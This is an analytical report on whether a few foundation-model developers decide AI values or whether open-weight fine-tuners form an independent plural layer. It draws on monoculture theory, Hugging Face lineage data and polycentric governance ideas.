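# Base-Model Concentration and Open-Weight Fine-Tuning as Sources of Plural AI Values

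## The two claims and what would count as a separate value center

Most AI systems that people now use, including chatbots, coding assistants and search tools, start from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that its developer or someone else then adapts to many uses. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a report from Stanford University, introduced the term. It chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished but many other systems are built on it. A handful of companies, the frontier developers, train the most capable foundation models. Some developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and thousands of people and organisations download those weights, change them and run the modified models on their own machines.

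Two claims about AI values start from these facts. The concentration claim is that the few companies that build foundation models in effect decide what AI systems value, whatever happens downstream. The plural-layer claim is that the people who modify and run open models also set values themselves, and are independent and numerous enough to matter. The dispute is over value authority, the effective power to decide which values an AI system expresses.

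### How values get into a model

A model's values are the positions that appear in its answers to questions on which people disagree, such as whether to help an adult with a dangerous hobby, how to weigh free speech against offence, and what children owe their parents. The term need not imply that the model cares about anything. A model's value profile is the pattern of its positions across a set of such questions.

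Those positions begin to form in pretraining. The developer gathers a very large amount of text, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. The developer's choices about which websites and languages to include and what to filter out matter, though nobody writes a value into the model at this stage. Bommasani and colleagues note that developers often pick text because it is convenient and accessible. The millions of people who wrote the text also shape the result, mostly without knowing it. The raw pretrained model continues any text in the manner of that text, so it can produce the views of a preacher or a pamphleteer equally well.

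Post-training turns the raw model into an assistant, and it has two main stages. In supervised fine-tuning, people (or another model) write example answers, and further training makes answers like them more probable. In preference optimization, raters compare answers and rank them. One common method fits a scoring function r to the rankings, so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

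and then trains the assistant towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started. Suppose raters see two answers to a question about abortion, one that argues for a side and one that lays out the positions and declines to choose, and prefer the neutral answer three times in four. The fitted gap in score is then ln 3, about 1.1, and training pushes the assistant towards neutrality on abortion and on questions like it. Whoever writes the raters' guidelines, and whoever picks the raters, has therefore set a value.

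The last step involves no training. An operator, the organisation that builds a product on a model, writes instructions that the model receives before the user's messages, such as to answer only questions about the operator's insurance policies or to answer within the teaching of its church. Bommasani and colleagues described the same capacity in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which a user could adapt to a new task with a plain-language prompt. Operator instructions don't change the weights, and another operator can give the same model opposite instructions. Where the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer also decides which instructions to permit and can withdraw access.

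For a closed model, one company does the pretraining and post-training and polices the operators. If a developer publishes the weights, it no longer controls the steps that come after release.

### Open weights and the four kinds of derivative

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data. It need not be open source in the software sense. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper based on a meeting of experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, points out that open-source software licences must permit nearly any use, and that many open models have licences that do not. Some developers release the raw pretrained model, some the finished assistant, and many both. This matters here because someone who starts from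 the finished assistant also starts from the developer's post-training choices.

A derivative is a model made from another model's weights, and that other model is its base model. Hugging Face, which runs the largest public repository of models, records four relations between a derivative and its base.

- A fine-tune results from further training on new data, which may alter every weight. The new data may carry values (a movement's writings, a new set of ranked answers) or only a skill, such as writing database queries.
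- An adapter is a small add-on that leaves the base weights frozen. In the usual design the maker replaces a weight table W with W + BA, where B and A are two thin tables and only these undergo training. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, about 16.8 million numbers, an adapter of rank 16 adds about 131,000.
- A merge combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them number by number. This requires models of the same shape, and in practice usually models with a common ancestor.
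- A quantization stores the same weights with fewer digits. A model of 7 billion weights takes about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 3.5 at 4 bits. Hugging Face advises uploaders to offer such copies for users with limited computing power. Their makers do not mean to change how the model behaves.

A base model and all its derivatives form a model family, and models that come from the same base by different routes are siblings. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) map the family of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. When they took their snapshot, the family consisted of IBM's model and 146 derivatives. Eighteen of these, five fine-tunes and thirteen quantizations, came directly from IBM's model. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had derivatives of their own, and the descendants of one extended the tree to five generations.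 The tree contains no merges, which would join its branches. The Hugging Face documentation gives an example of a merged model that lists two parents, InfinityRP and a variant of Mistral 7B.

The thirteen quantizations in the first generation of the Granite tree put IBM's choices on more machines without adding new choices, so the size of a family is a poor guide to how many people set values in it. The tree can also miss influence through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Behaviour can pass between the two models even though no weights do, and none of the four recorded relations covers this.

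### The case that a few builders decide

Bommasani and colleagues give the fullest early statement of the worry, which centers on what they call homogenization, the tendency for more and more applications to rest on the same few models. In 2021 they wrote that nearly all leading language systems were already adaptations of a few foundation models, and that adapted models inherit the flaws of the original. They compare a foundation model to a part used in many makes of car or aeroplane, where a manufacturing fault in the part affects all of them.

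They see two harms in this. The first is to individuals. If employers, lenders and agencies all build on the same model, a person whom one system rejects for an arbitrary reason may be rejected by the next for the same reason. This is the danger of monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same model or component. Economists and computer scientists have since modelled it formally. The second harm concerns values more directly. Bommasani and colleagues fear that foundation models will act as a cultural leveller, "spreading one implicit perspective, often a socially dominant one", across many fields of use. They think adding more builders would not necessarily help, because models that learn from similar data tend to acquire similar biases and errors.

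A parallel argument about power starts from the fact that only a few institutions have the computing resources to train the largest models. Bommasani and colleagues expect that, if scale remains decisive, the builders will be well-funded start-ups, the existing technology giants and states, in an industry that may come to resemble defence or semiconductor manufacturing. Decision rights then concentrate among those who control the models. When a government agency adopts one for public services, it gives up some of its own discretion to the supplier.

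A proponent of the concentration claim can accept that open weights exist and still defend the claim. Many people lack the machines to modify a large model or even to load it, which is why Bommasani and colleagues conclude that release alone does not democratize access. Bateman and colleagues observe that a small number of for-profit companies have made most of the decisions about release, largely in private. In its strongest form, the claim requires only that everyone downstream works on material someone else selected, starts from dispositions someone else trained in, and gets the next version only if someone else chooses to publish it. This can be true without a conspiracy or identical models.

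The weak point is the inheritance step. Bommasani and colleagues predict amplified bias where many fields use one model "with minimal adaptation", but they allow that developers may remove an inherited behaviour if they act against it during each adaptation. They say that homogenization is not inevitable and that the extent of uniform failure among derivatives needs more research. Their examples are also mostly errors and biases, such as the Anglocentric way that BERT, a Google language model, measures similarity between words. They were writing before preference-trained assistants reached a mass public. It is reasonable to guess that a derivative inherits its base's position on euthanasia as it inherits a skewed measure of word similarity, but that guess needs its own evidence.

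### The case for a plural layer

Defenders of open weights begin with permanence. Once a developer publishes weights, Bateman and colleagues write, anyone with sufficient skill and resources gains a wide-ranging and lasting ability to apply, alter and adapt the model, and the developer has little means of monitoring or restricting what follows. No later change of company policy reaches a copy on somebody else's disk. The benefits that advocates expect from this, as the same paper lists them, include less market concentration, a wider spread of technological power and more agency for ordinary people. (An open letter of July 2026 on open weights belongs to the same argument and comes up later, with the evidence on access.)

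A defender can also argue that a model's values come mostly from post-training. Only a few developers can afford pretraining, which produces a raw model that can produce text expressing nearly any view. Post-training costs far less and turns that model into an assistant with a recognisable set of values. If this is right, the builders' near-monopoly covers the stage that matters least for values, and a university, a ministry or a determined amateur can carry out the stage that matters most. Their models do not need to match the frontier either. A diocese that wants a model to answer questions about doctrine only needs one that does so adequately.

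The clearest example of the plural-layer claim is a community that retrains a model in its own language, on its own texts. Bommasani and colleagues worry about concentration, but they note that releasing models can allow people to adapt them to languages that commercial providers serve badly. They also name grassroots efforts such as Masakhane, which works on African languages, and EleutherAI, which builds open models, as encouraging alternatives.

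Bateman and colleagues also include the main reservations in their paper. People who are free to install a community's values in a model are also free to remove its safeguards. A download is of little use to people without cloud infrastructure, technical training or language expertise, and a model with a permissive licence can still work poorly outside English. Most importantly, the case is that anyone *can* reset a model's values, which leaves open how many people do, how far the values move when they try, and who uses the results.

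### What polycentric means

Political scientists had a similar dispute long before AI. In the 1950s, reformers considered American metropolitan areas, with their overlapping cities, counties and special districts, disorderly. They saw "too many governments and not enough government" and wanted one dominant center. In *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) replied that the patchwork might be a working system. They called such a system polycentric, meaning that it has many formally independent centers of decision. They left it as an empirical question for each case whether the centers actually act independently or depend on one another. The centers may behave as a system if they take account of one another as competitors, make contracts, cooperate, or use some central mechanism to settle conflicts. A footnote extends the concept to water resources,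 international affairs and "a variety of other situations".

So neither formal independence nor a large number of centers proves much by itself. The political scientist Michael McGinnis argues that an orderly outcome should stay out of the definition, since nobody can presume it in advance. Vincent Ostrom returned to the idea a decade later in *Polycentricity* (1972) and conceded that he and his co-authors had "seriously neglected" the general system of rules within which the centers act. His fuller account, which borrows from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, describes many elements that act independently while adjusting to one another under general rules. He also kept the 1961 view of a system as a set of ordered relationships that persists through time.

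Aligica and Tarko (2012), in *Polycentricity*, sharpened this into necessary conditions by comparing cases such as science, free markets, common law and constitutional democracy. They found that all of these share three features. The centers act on their differing opinions rather than only voicing them. The different layers of decision-making run their own operations without direction from above. And the people subject to the shared rules find those rules useful and can see roughly what follows from them. Many other features may vary, including territory, how members reach collective decisions and the terms of entry, and by their count these variations allow 288 possible types. In their account, polycentricity fails when one center gains control, which makes the order monocentric, or when there are many centers but the shared rules no longer bind them, which produces disorder.

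### Five tests

The following tests apply these ideas to AI models. They are this report's working criteria; none of the political scientists proposed them or had AI in mind.

A center is independent if it can set a model's values without the base developer's consent. This criterion comes from the 1961 definition and from Aligica and Tarko's autonomous layers. It has a legal side, whether the licence allows the change, and a technical one, because permission to retrain a model is of little use if the old values survive the retraining.

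Divergence means that the values actually differ. This criterion comes from Aligica and Tarko's requirement that opinions be put into practice. A group that could retrain a model but leaves it unchanged has not exercised separate authority. A derivative must be compared with both its base and the other derivatives of that base. If every derivative moves away from the base in the same direction, the base's builder has lost some control, but the family is no more varied than before.

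Reach means that people use the model. This criterion has the weakest basis in the literature, which deals with governments and markets that already have citizens and customers. A model that only its maker runs can have its own values, but it makes no decisions for anyone else.

The persistence test is whether a center can continue if its supplier stops. Vincent Ostrom meant the endurance of a whole system, and the test applies his idea to a single center. Continuing to run is the easy part, since a downloaded copy goes on working. The harder part is moving to another base model, with the center's values intact, once the old one falls behind.

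The common-rules test is whether the centers adjust to one another under shared rules. The obvious candidates for these rules are licences, repository policies, conventions for documenting models and public law. Without such adjustment, even thousands of independent, divergent, popular and durable models would be plural but not polycentric, so the plural-layer claim could hold where the word "polycentric" does not apply.

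No one kind of evidence can settle all five tests for open models in general.

| Kind of evidence | Tests it bears on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of shared models | Shows when a lack of divergence would do harm, and what rules might help | How alike any actual models are |
| Repository records | Independence (licences, lineage); some signs of common rules | Whether a derivative's values changed at all |
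| Records of use and ownership | Reach; persistence | What values the models in use express |
| Training experiments | Independence, on its technical side; how much divergence is possible | Whether people outside the laboratory do the same |
| Comparisons of released models | Divergence | Why the models differ, and whether anyone uses them |
| Case reports | All five, for one organisation at a time | How typical the organisation is |

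The two claims depend on different rows. The strict form of the concentration claim fails if experiments show that modest retraining changes a model's values substantially and comparisons show that released derivatives have in fact diverged. Its proponents could then argue that the divergent models have little reach or are unlikely to persist. The plural-layer claim has to meet more conditions, because its defenders must find independence, divergence, reach and persistence in the same models. For example, a widely downloaded quantization and a highly original fine-tune with no users would not together count as a separate value center.

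## What theory predicts when many systems share one model

Most formal work on monoculture concerns hiring and lending, where researchers can count who gets the job or the loan. It describes what happens to decisions when many parties rely on one system, so applying it to the concentration claim, which is about values, requires a further argument.

### Two firms and one shared ranking

The standard model comes from Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Every candidate has a true value, the same for both firms, which neither can observe. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm. The human evaluators' rankings are noisy and independent of each other. The algorithm's ranking is also noisy but somewhat more accurate, and because there is only one vendor,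 two firms that use the algorithm receive the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest remaining name on its list. Social welfare is the total value of the two people hired.

Sharing an algorithm hurts the firm that hires second. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If it used its own evaluator instead, it would get that evaluator's first choice whenever the two rankings disagreed about who was best. For many kinds of noise, the first choice from a new ranking is better on average than the second choice from an equally accurate existing one. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a hiring committee with two posts to fill, which may do better to rank the candidates again the next day than to hire the second person on its original list.

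In a small example with invented numbers, three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0. Rankings follow the Mallows model, one of the noise models in the paper, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. The factor is 2 for the human evaluators and 2.2 for the algorithm, so a human evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The average value of a firm's hire is as follows.

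| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.282 | 1.239 |

The algorithm gives each firm a better hire whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it and get 1.239 each. They would have gotten 1.241 each if both had kept their evaluators.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that cases like this exist whenever two conditions hold. Write π and σ for two independent rankings of equal accuracy, and π₁ and π₂ for the values of the first and second candidates in π. The first condition is

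E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0,

which means that when the two rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top name on a list is still worth more on average than the second name. The other condition is that a firm does better when the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking, because a careless rival more often leaves the best candidate behind. Given both, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt to their joint loss.

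The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the evaluators and improves it until a firm whose rival uses it does equally well with the algorithm or its own evaluator. The rival now hires more accurately than before, so the firm is worse off than when both used evaluators, and the same is true of the rival. A slight further improvement makes adoption strictly better for each firm, yet both remain worse off than when they used evaluators. The paper compares this result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow everyone's journey.

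The computed losses are mostly small. With three candidates, values spread evenly around zero and normally distributed noise, welfare can fall by about 4%. In a case with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. Losses can be larger, and in some cases the firms end up with negative welfare when positive welfare was achievable. The effect also depends on the type of noise. Under the Plackett-Luce model of ranking, sharing makes no difference. With fifteen candidates and heavier-tailed noise, a firm can even do better by using the same ranking as its rival. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the evaluators, both firms gain from adopting it.

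A later paper, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), gives a tight bound on how much welfare a hiring market can lose when firms that share advice each act in their own interest. It concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk in that setting, but leaves the question open for other models of monoculture.

### Counting the people whom every system fails

Kleinberg and Raghavan measure the harm to firms. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure the harm to the people whom the firms judge. They also widen the idea of monoculture to cover systems that share only a component, such as training data or a foundation model. Their component-sharing hypothesis is that the more components deployed systems share, the more often the same people will fail with all of them. They call this outcome homogenization. For k systems with failure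 rates f₁ to f_k, their measure for individuals is

H = (share of people who fail with all k systems) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_k).

The denominator is the share of people whom every system would fail if the systems' failures were independent. H is 1 when the observed share equals this expected share, and above 1 when it is larger.

Suppose three lenders' systems each reject 10% of the same 100,000 applicants. If their decisions were independent, all three would reject 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of the applicants, or 100 people. If all three rejected the same 2,000 people, the observed rate would be 0.02 and H would be 0.02 / 0.001 = 20. If all three rejected the same 10,000 people, H would be 100. Each lender rejects exactly 10% in all of these cases, so an auditor who examined one lender at a time would see no difference.

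Bommasani and colleagues allow a failure in this formula to mean simply an unfavourable outcome where nobody can say which decision was right, as in much of hiring.

### What happened when systems shared data and models

To test the effect of shared data, Bommasani and colleagues trained prediction models on German credit contracts, a US census survey of 3.6 million people and records of law students. From the census data, for example, separate models predicted whether a person had a job, their income relative to the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. The researchers compared training all the models on the same records with training each on its own set of records from the same source. They repeated this for four types of model and averaged the results over 25 runs.

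Models that shared records generally failed the same people more often than models with separate records, though their error rates were nearly identical. In some settings, however, the overlap in failures was similar or even greater with separate records, and the difference shrank as the datasets grew. The measure also revealed harm that a comparison of groups would miss. In the census data, overlap was close to what independence predicts for racial groups but clearly higher for individuals.

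The experiments on shared models are closer to the case of derivatives, and their results were mixed. For images, the researchers trained classifiers to spot earrings or necklaces in photographs of celebrities. They built some on CLIP, an image-and-text model from OpenAI, and trained others from scratch. The classifiers trained from scratch overlapped most in their failures, although the hypothesis predicted they would overlap least. The researchers suspect that these classifiers picked up quirks of the celebrity dataset because they had seen nothing else, and that CLIP's much broader training kept the others from doing so.

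The language experiments used RoBERTa, a model from Facebook, on four tasks that included sorting film reviews and detecting hate speech. The researchers compared three ways of adapting the base. Probing freezes the base and trains only a small classifier. BitFit adjusts one small class of parameters and leaves 99.92% of the base unchanged. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter. Probing produced the most overlap, as predicted. But BitFit and full fine-tuning produced about the same amount, although BitFit kept almost all of the base's parameters and full fine-tuning kept none. The researchers concluded that the number of shared parameters is probably the wrong way to think about model sharing.

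The RoBERTa results give some reason to doubt that an adapter, which leaves the base weights frozen, necessarily keeps behaviour closer to the base model than a full fine-tune does. This matters for anyone reading a family tree of models. However, the results come from small classifiers built for accuracy, and none of the tasks involved an opinion.

### How much agreement counts as too much

The denominator of H treats everyone as equally likely to fail, which is rarely true. If a tenth of applicants have almost no credit history, and each of the three lenders rejects 55% of them and 5% of everyone else, each lender's overall rejection rate is still 10%. Even if the lenders decide independently within each group, all three will reject 0.1 × 0.55³ + 0.9 × 0.05³, or about 1.7%, of applicants. H is then nearly 17 although the lenders share nothing. The observed 2% is only a little above this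 baseline.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, develop this objection in general form. (Raghavan is also an author of the 2021 hiring model.) Any claim that models agree too much compares their agreement with a null model, the analyst's chosen assumption about how much independent systems would agree. Earlier studies of language models mostly based the null model on each model's accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would then both be right or both be wrong 82% of the time by chance, and any agreement above that would count as monoculture.

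Jo and colleagues added a single feature to this, question difficulty. They borrowed item response theory from educational testing, in which the probability that model j answers question i correctly is

P(correct) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ).

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, aᵢ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the result into a probability. They applied this formula to 72 models on about 14,000 exam questions and to 451 mostly open-weight models on about 12,000 harder questions. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative. Models had looked alike partly because they all got easy questions right and hard ones wrong.

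The adjustment can go too far. Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible null model can explain any pattern of agreement as independence, so an analyst who keeps adding features will eventually find no monoculture. The result also depends on which models are included. When they estimated question difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, those models seemed uncorrelated, because any question that all of them got wrong counted as hard. The correlation appeared once they added other companies' models, which is why they say monoculture is hard to measure in the very places it exists.

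Their most useful result for this dispute comes from the larger set of mostly open-weight models, which fell into two clusters when ability was modelled in two dimensions instead of one. Neither accuracy nor specialisation in particular subjects explained the clusters well. They corresponded more closely to the models' origins, meaning their contributors, families and development pipelines. Jo and colleagues take this as evidence of some real monoculture. It also suggests that ancestry can affect behaviour, at least in which exam questions a model gets right.

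They advise analysts to decide in advance, on theoretical grounds, what a null model may account for, and then to check whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices. This choice matters in a study of model families because an analyst who treats a common training pipeline as ordinary background has already removed the inheritance that the concentration claim is about. The baseline matters for deciding whether the shared model is to blame, but it doesn't help the applicants whom all three lenders reject, who have no loan whether the cause is a shared model or a thin credit file.

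### When training again helps

If sharing does cause joint failures, a natural remedy is to train several models and hope that they make different errors. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, work out when this succeeds. They study a learner that must use one dataset to supply k accurate models to k decision-makers, with a low probability that all k models are wrong about the same person.

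Sometimes the fault lies in the training data. Suppose a qualified group makes up 1% of applicants and the training set has 100 records. The chance that the set contains nobody from the group is 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%. In that case the data contain no evidence that these people are qualified, and every model trained on the set may reject them, however many models there are. With 300 records the chance falls to about 5%. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case no procedure can avoid the need for more independent data, and that the amount required grows with the logarithm of the desired reliability.

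In other cases the error comes from chance events during training, such as the random starting point. Repeating the training with fresh randomness then helps a great deal if the procedure is stable, meaning that with its randomness held fixed, it gives the same prediction about a person on most datasets from the same source. If the procedure errs about someone 5% of the time and is unstable 1% of the time, then by their bound, the probability that three runs all err about that person is below 1% for at least 90% of datasets. They add that dividing a larger dataset among the models is usually more efficient, unless someone needs the stability for its own sake.

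The pretraining text of a base model resembles the single dataset in this account. If the analogy holds, a dozen developers who post-train the same base on similar material will not fill a gap in what it learned about a small community, but one who adds that community's own texts might. This extends the theorem well beyond its stated conditions, because Cohen and colleagues assume yes-or-no decisions with a fixed correct answer. They list systems that share pretrained components as a topic for future work.

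### Who invests in the final product

The theories above take the shared model as given. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, ask how much a general developer and a downstream specialist will each put into it. The two first bargain over δ, the developer's share of the revenue. The developer then brings the model to performance level α₀, and the specialist raises it to α₁. Revenue equals α₁, and each side gets its share minus its costs:

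developer: δα₁ − c₀α₀²

specialist: (1 − δ)α₁ − c₁(α₁ − α₀)²

The worked solutions use quadratic costs, where c₀ and c₁ measure how expensive improvement is for the developer and the specialist. Solving backwards from the specialist's choice shows that the developer invests up to α₀ = δ/(2c₀) and the specialist adds (1 − δ)/(2c₁). Each side contributes more when its share is larger and its costs are lower.

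Suppose c₀ is 1 and c₁ is 0.5, so improving the model costs the specialist less. A developer who takes all the revenue gets no help from the specialist, brings the model's performance to 0.5 and makes a profit of 0.25. If it keeps only two thirds, each side adds one third of a unit of performance, and the developer's profit rises to 0.33. A developer who could dictate terms would therefore give up a third of the revenue, and the specialist would supply half of the finished product's performance. If the specialist's costs were at least as high as the developer's, a developer with that power would keep all the revenue and the specialist would add nothing.

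Laufer and colleagues find three kinds of behaviour when there are many specialists. Contributors invest in the model before they sell it. Free-riders sell it as it is, and abstainers make no deal, so the technology never reaches their field. A free-rider therefore passes on the developer's value choices unchanged, and only a contributor can alter them.

The bargaining model predicts who puts in effort, not whose values prevail. It treats performance as a single number that both sides want to raise, so they can disagree about money but never about what a good answer is. The specialist can add to the developer's work but cannot undo it, whereas changing an AI model's values often requires undoing some of that work. The bargaining model also fits commercial licensing better than open weights. A developer that gives its model away takes no share of the revenue (δ = 0), so the formula predicts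 that it will invest nothing. Companies do release expensive models for free, so they must expect some return that the bargaining model leaves out. The plural layer depends on that return, because without it there would be no new bases to modify.

### From shared errors to shared values

An error is a departure from a right answer. The hiring model gives every candidate a true value, and Cohen and colleagues assume a fixed correct label, so less overlap in mistakes is always better for the person concerned. The same isn't true of answers about euthanasia, where agreement might reflect one company's preferences or a position that many thoughtful people reach separately. On some questions, such as whether to help someone poison a neighbour, almost everybody wants all systems to agree. A measure of overlap in values therefore can't show harm until someone has said which positions ought to vary.

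The baseline problem is also worse for values than for exams. Fully independent models would still agree on questions where most people agree, just as they would on easy exam questions. Jo and colleagues point out that using people as the baseline commits the analyst to a particular population and a view of human diversity. They also say it is still unclear what a suitable null model would be for free-form text, which is how assistants mostly express values.

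Kleinberg and Raghavan's welfare loss does not carry over either. It occurs because a candidate whom one firm hires is no longer available to the other, whereas any number of assistants can hold the same position on free speech. Their point about incentives may carry over. Each firm has a good reason to choose the most accurate tool, and none of them considers the harm that results when everyone chooses the same one. Makers of derivatives who each pick the strongest available base are in a similar position. If a variety of starting points is worth having, no single maker has much reason to use a weaker base to preserve it.

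Outcome homogenization transfers more easily, because a failure can be an unfavourable outcome without being a mistake. Someone who asks three assistants for help with a lawful but dangerous hobby, and gets three refusals that go back to one company's post-training, has failed with all three. Bommasani and colleagues draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who holds that a just society is one in which people relate to each other as equals. On this view, one refusal does little harm, and serious harm begins when a person is shut out everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues allow that losing most of one's options might sometimes be enough. If serious harm does require being shut out everywhere, a single good alternative could remove the worst harm even where nearly all systems share a base. The person would have to be able to find and run that alternative, so the argument supports the plural-layer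 claim only as far as the layer's models reach people.

The biggest difference between inherited errors and inherited values is intention. Downstream developers inherit errors they do not want and often have not noticed, but they may deliberately set out to change a model's values. They can do this without discovering any hidden fact, using examples of the answers they prefer and a training procedure that makes the change last. Experiments can test whether the change lasts. A shared base therefore does not imply shared values in the way that a group missing from the data implies shared mistakes.

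However, downstream developers can deliberately change only the values they think about. A diocese that trains a model on doctrine may never check its answers about policing, debt or the treatment of animals. On those subjects, the base developer's choices persist unless the new training happens to disturb them, as they do wherever the downstream developer is a free-rider. Theory therefore supports part of the concentration claim, that base developers set defaults which hold wherever nobody downstream has the motive, money or awareness to change them. None of these theoretical models implies the stronger claim that a few companies decide what AI systems value whatever happens downstream.

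If the weaker claim is right, derivatives should stay closest to their base on questions their makers did not train for. On those questions, they should also be closer to the base than unrelated models of similar ability are. The comparison with unrelated models is needed because models from different companies learn from much of the same web text and will agree on many things without a common ancestor.

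## What repository records show about derivatives

If a base developer's choices persist unless someone downstream deliberately changes them, it matters how many people do so. Hugging Face's public records are the largest source of evidence on this. For each model, they include labels, a download count and often a written description, but none of the model's answers. Researchers can use them to learn who built on which models and how often people downloaded the results, but can only guess at the models' values.

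### Building the family trees

Laufer and colleagues mapped IBM's Granite family as part of a survey of all 1.86 million models on Hugging Face in mid-2025. They first collected each model's metadata, a set of structured labels such as author, licence, task and supported languages. They then downloaded the model cards, the free-text pages on which makers describe their models. About two thirds of models had a card, and the median card was 238 words long. Some of the metadata labels name the base model and its relation to the derivative. The researchers drew a line from parent to child for each such label, which produced a set of family trees with 191,072 fine-tuning links.

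Many of the trees are wide and shallow, with one popular base model and numerous direct children, though some lines run to nearly 40 generations. FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, has the most children, so much of what the trees contain has little to do with the opinions of assistants.

The recorded links between derivatives and base models depend on what makers choose to report. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* that naming a base model is optional and that no mechanism exists to check the claim. A maker can leave the entry out, get it wrong, or re-upload somebody else's model. A derivative with no recorded parent looks like a new base. Laufer and colleagues also treat two sizes of the same company's model as separate bases if the company uploaded them separately. Both problems make the ecosystem look less concentrated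 than it is.

Ogawa and colleagues propose to check ancestry from behaviour instead. Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model gives to its training examples, and a child that starts from its parent's weights keeps much of that gain. If one model shows the gain from task A, and another shows the gains from both A and B, the second probably descends from the first. The researchers built 25 small trees from three base models and seven tasks. Given the original training examples, their method identified the right parent 74% of the time, compared with at most 17% for guessing. The method requires a list of the tasks that developers trained on, so it can't yet be used to audit all of Hugging Face. The experiment does give direct evidence, in controlled conditions, that traces of a parent's training survive the child's. However, these traces concern how well a model fits task data, not its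 answers to moral questions such as euthanasia.

### Why siblings look more alike than parent and child

Laufer and colleagues next asked how much related models resemble each other. They turned each model's metadata into a list of numbers, one for each term, such as the name of a licence or a dataset. The number is the count of the term in that model's metadata, multiplied by a weight that is larger for rare terms. For two such lists v and w,

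similarity = (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖),

which is 1 if the two models use the same terms in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. They used only fine-tuning links here, because merges have several parents and because adapters and quantizations rarely have offspring. A popular base can have an enormous number of sibling pairs (500 children make 124,750), so they estimated the averages from samples.

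Members of a family were much more alike than models paired at random, but siblings were more alike than parent and child. Independent random changes would produce the opposite pattern. If each child inherited its parent's labels and changed one in ten of them independently of the other children, it would share 90% of its labels with the parent but only about 81% with a sibling. If the children all changed the same labels in the same way, they would still share 90% with the parent but would be identical to each other. Laufer and colleagues conclude that change between generations is both fast and directional. The general pattern held when they repeated the comparison with two other measures of similarity, and on model cards as well as metadata.

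If values behaved like this, derivatives would pass only half of the divergence test, since they would differ from their base but hardly from one another. However, the comparison covers only labels and descriptions. Two models fine-tuned on the writings of opposed political movements would look nearly identical if their makers used the same software, licence and language. Software may explain part of the similarity between siblings. About 30% of derivative models have cards that contain a phrase such as "automatically generated", which Laufer and colleagues trace to fine-tuning and adapter tools. A tool that gives the same labels to every model it produces would make siblings look alike even if their makers didn't choose those labels.

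### Licences, languages and descriptions

Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 cases in which a parent and child model both had a licence on record. The licences differed in 14.98% of them, or about 48,000. When the researchers ranked the twenty most common licences so that as many changes as possible ran down the list, 84% of the changes did. The top of the list consists mostly of restrictive licences that developers wrote for their own models, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. General-purpose licences, which permit almost any use or require only that people share their changes on the same terms, are lower down.

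Gemma's licence forbids certain uses, including sexual chatbots, and requires anyone who distributes a derivative to pass the licence on. When a derivative of a Gemma-licensed model has a different licence, the most common replacements are Apache 2.0 and MIT, which contain neither condition. Laufer and colleagues infer that the pull towards openness is stronger than the fear of legal action. Use restrictions express a developer's values in legal form, so a maker who drops them is acting as an independent center, with or without permission. Dropping them also counts against the common-rules test, since a polycentric order needs rules that its members follow. In the other 85% of cases the licence label stayed the same, which may reflect agreement, caution or a field that was filled in automatically.

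Base models with large families tend to list many languages, while their children tend to list one or a few, usually English, which is the opposite of what defenders of a plural layer would hope. Because a model can list several languages, the researchers measured change as a proportion. If a parent lists A, B and C and its child lists B, C and D, they share two of four languages, so the change is one half. More than 75% of the models that listed any language included English, and Chinese came second with 4.4%. The researchers found no matching drift towards Chinese, although Chinese companies were releasing more models.

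The strongest example for the plural layer was a community that retrains a model in its own language, and these figures suggest that such communities are a small minority of makers. The figures are weaker evidence of whether the communities exist or succeed, since a large number of English fine-tunes doesn't prevent someone from making a good one in Yoruba. Hugging Face (2026), in a survey of its own platform, reports that communities around a language or a subject often keep using and reusing their models even when total downloads are modest. The language label is also ambiguous, because a maker who adds English training data may list only English, though the model can still answer in the other languages it learned from its parent.

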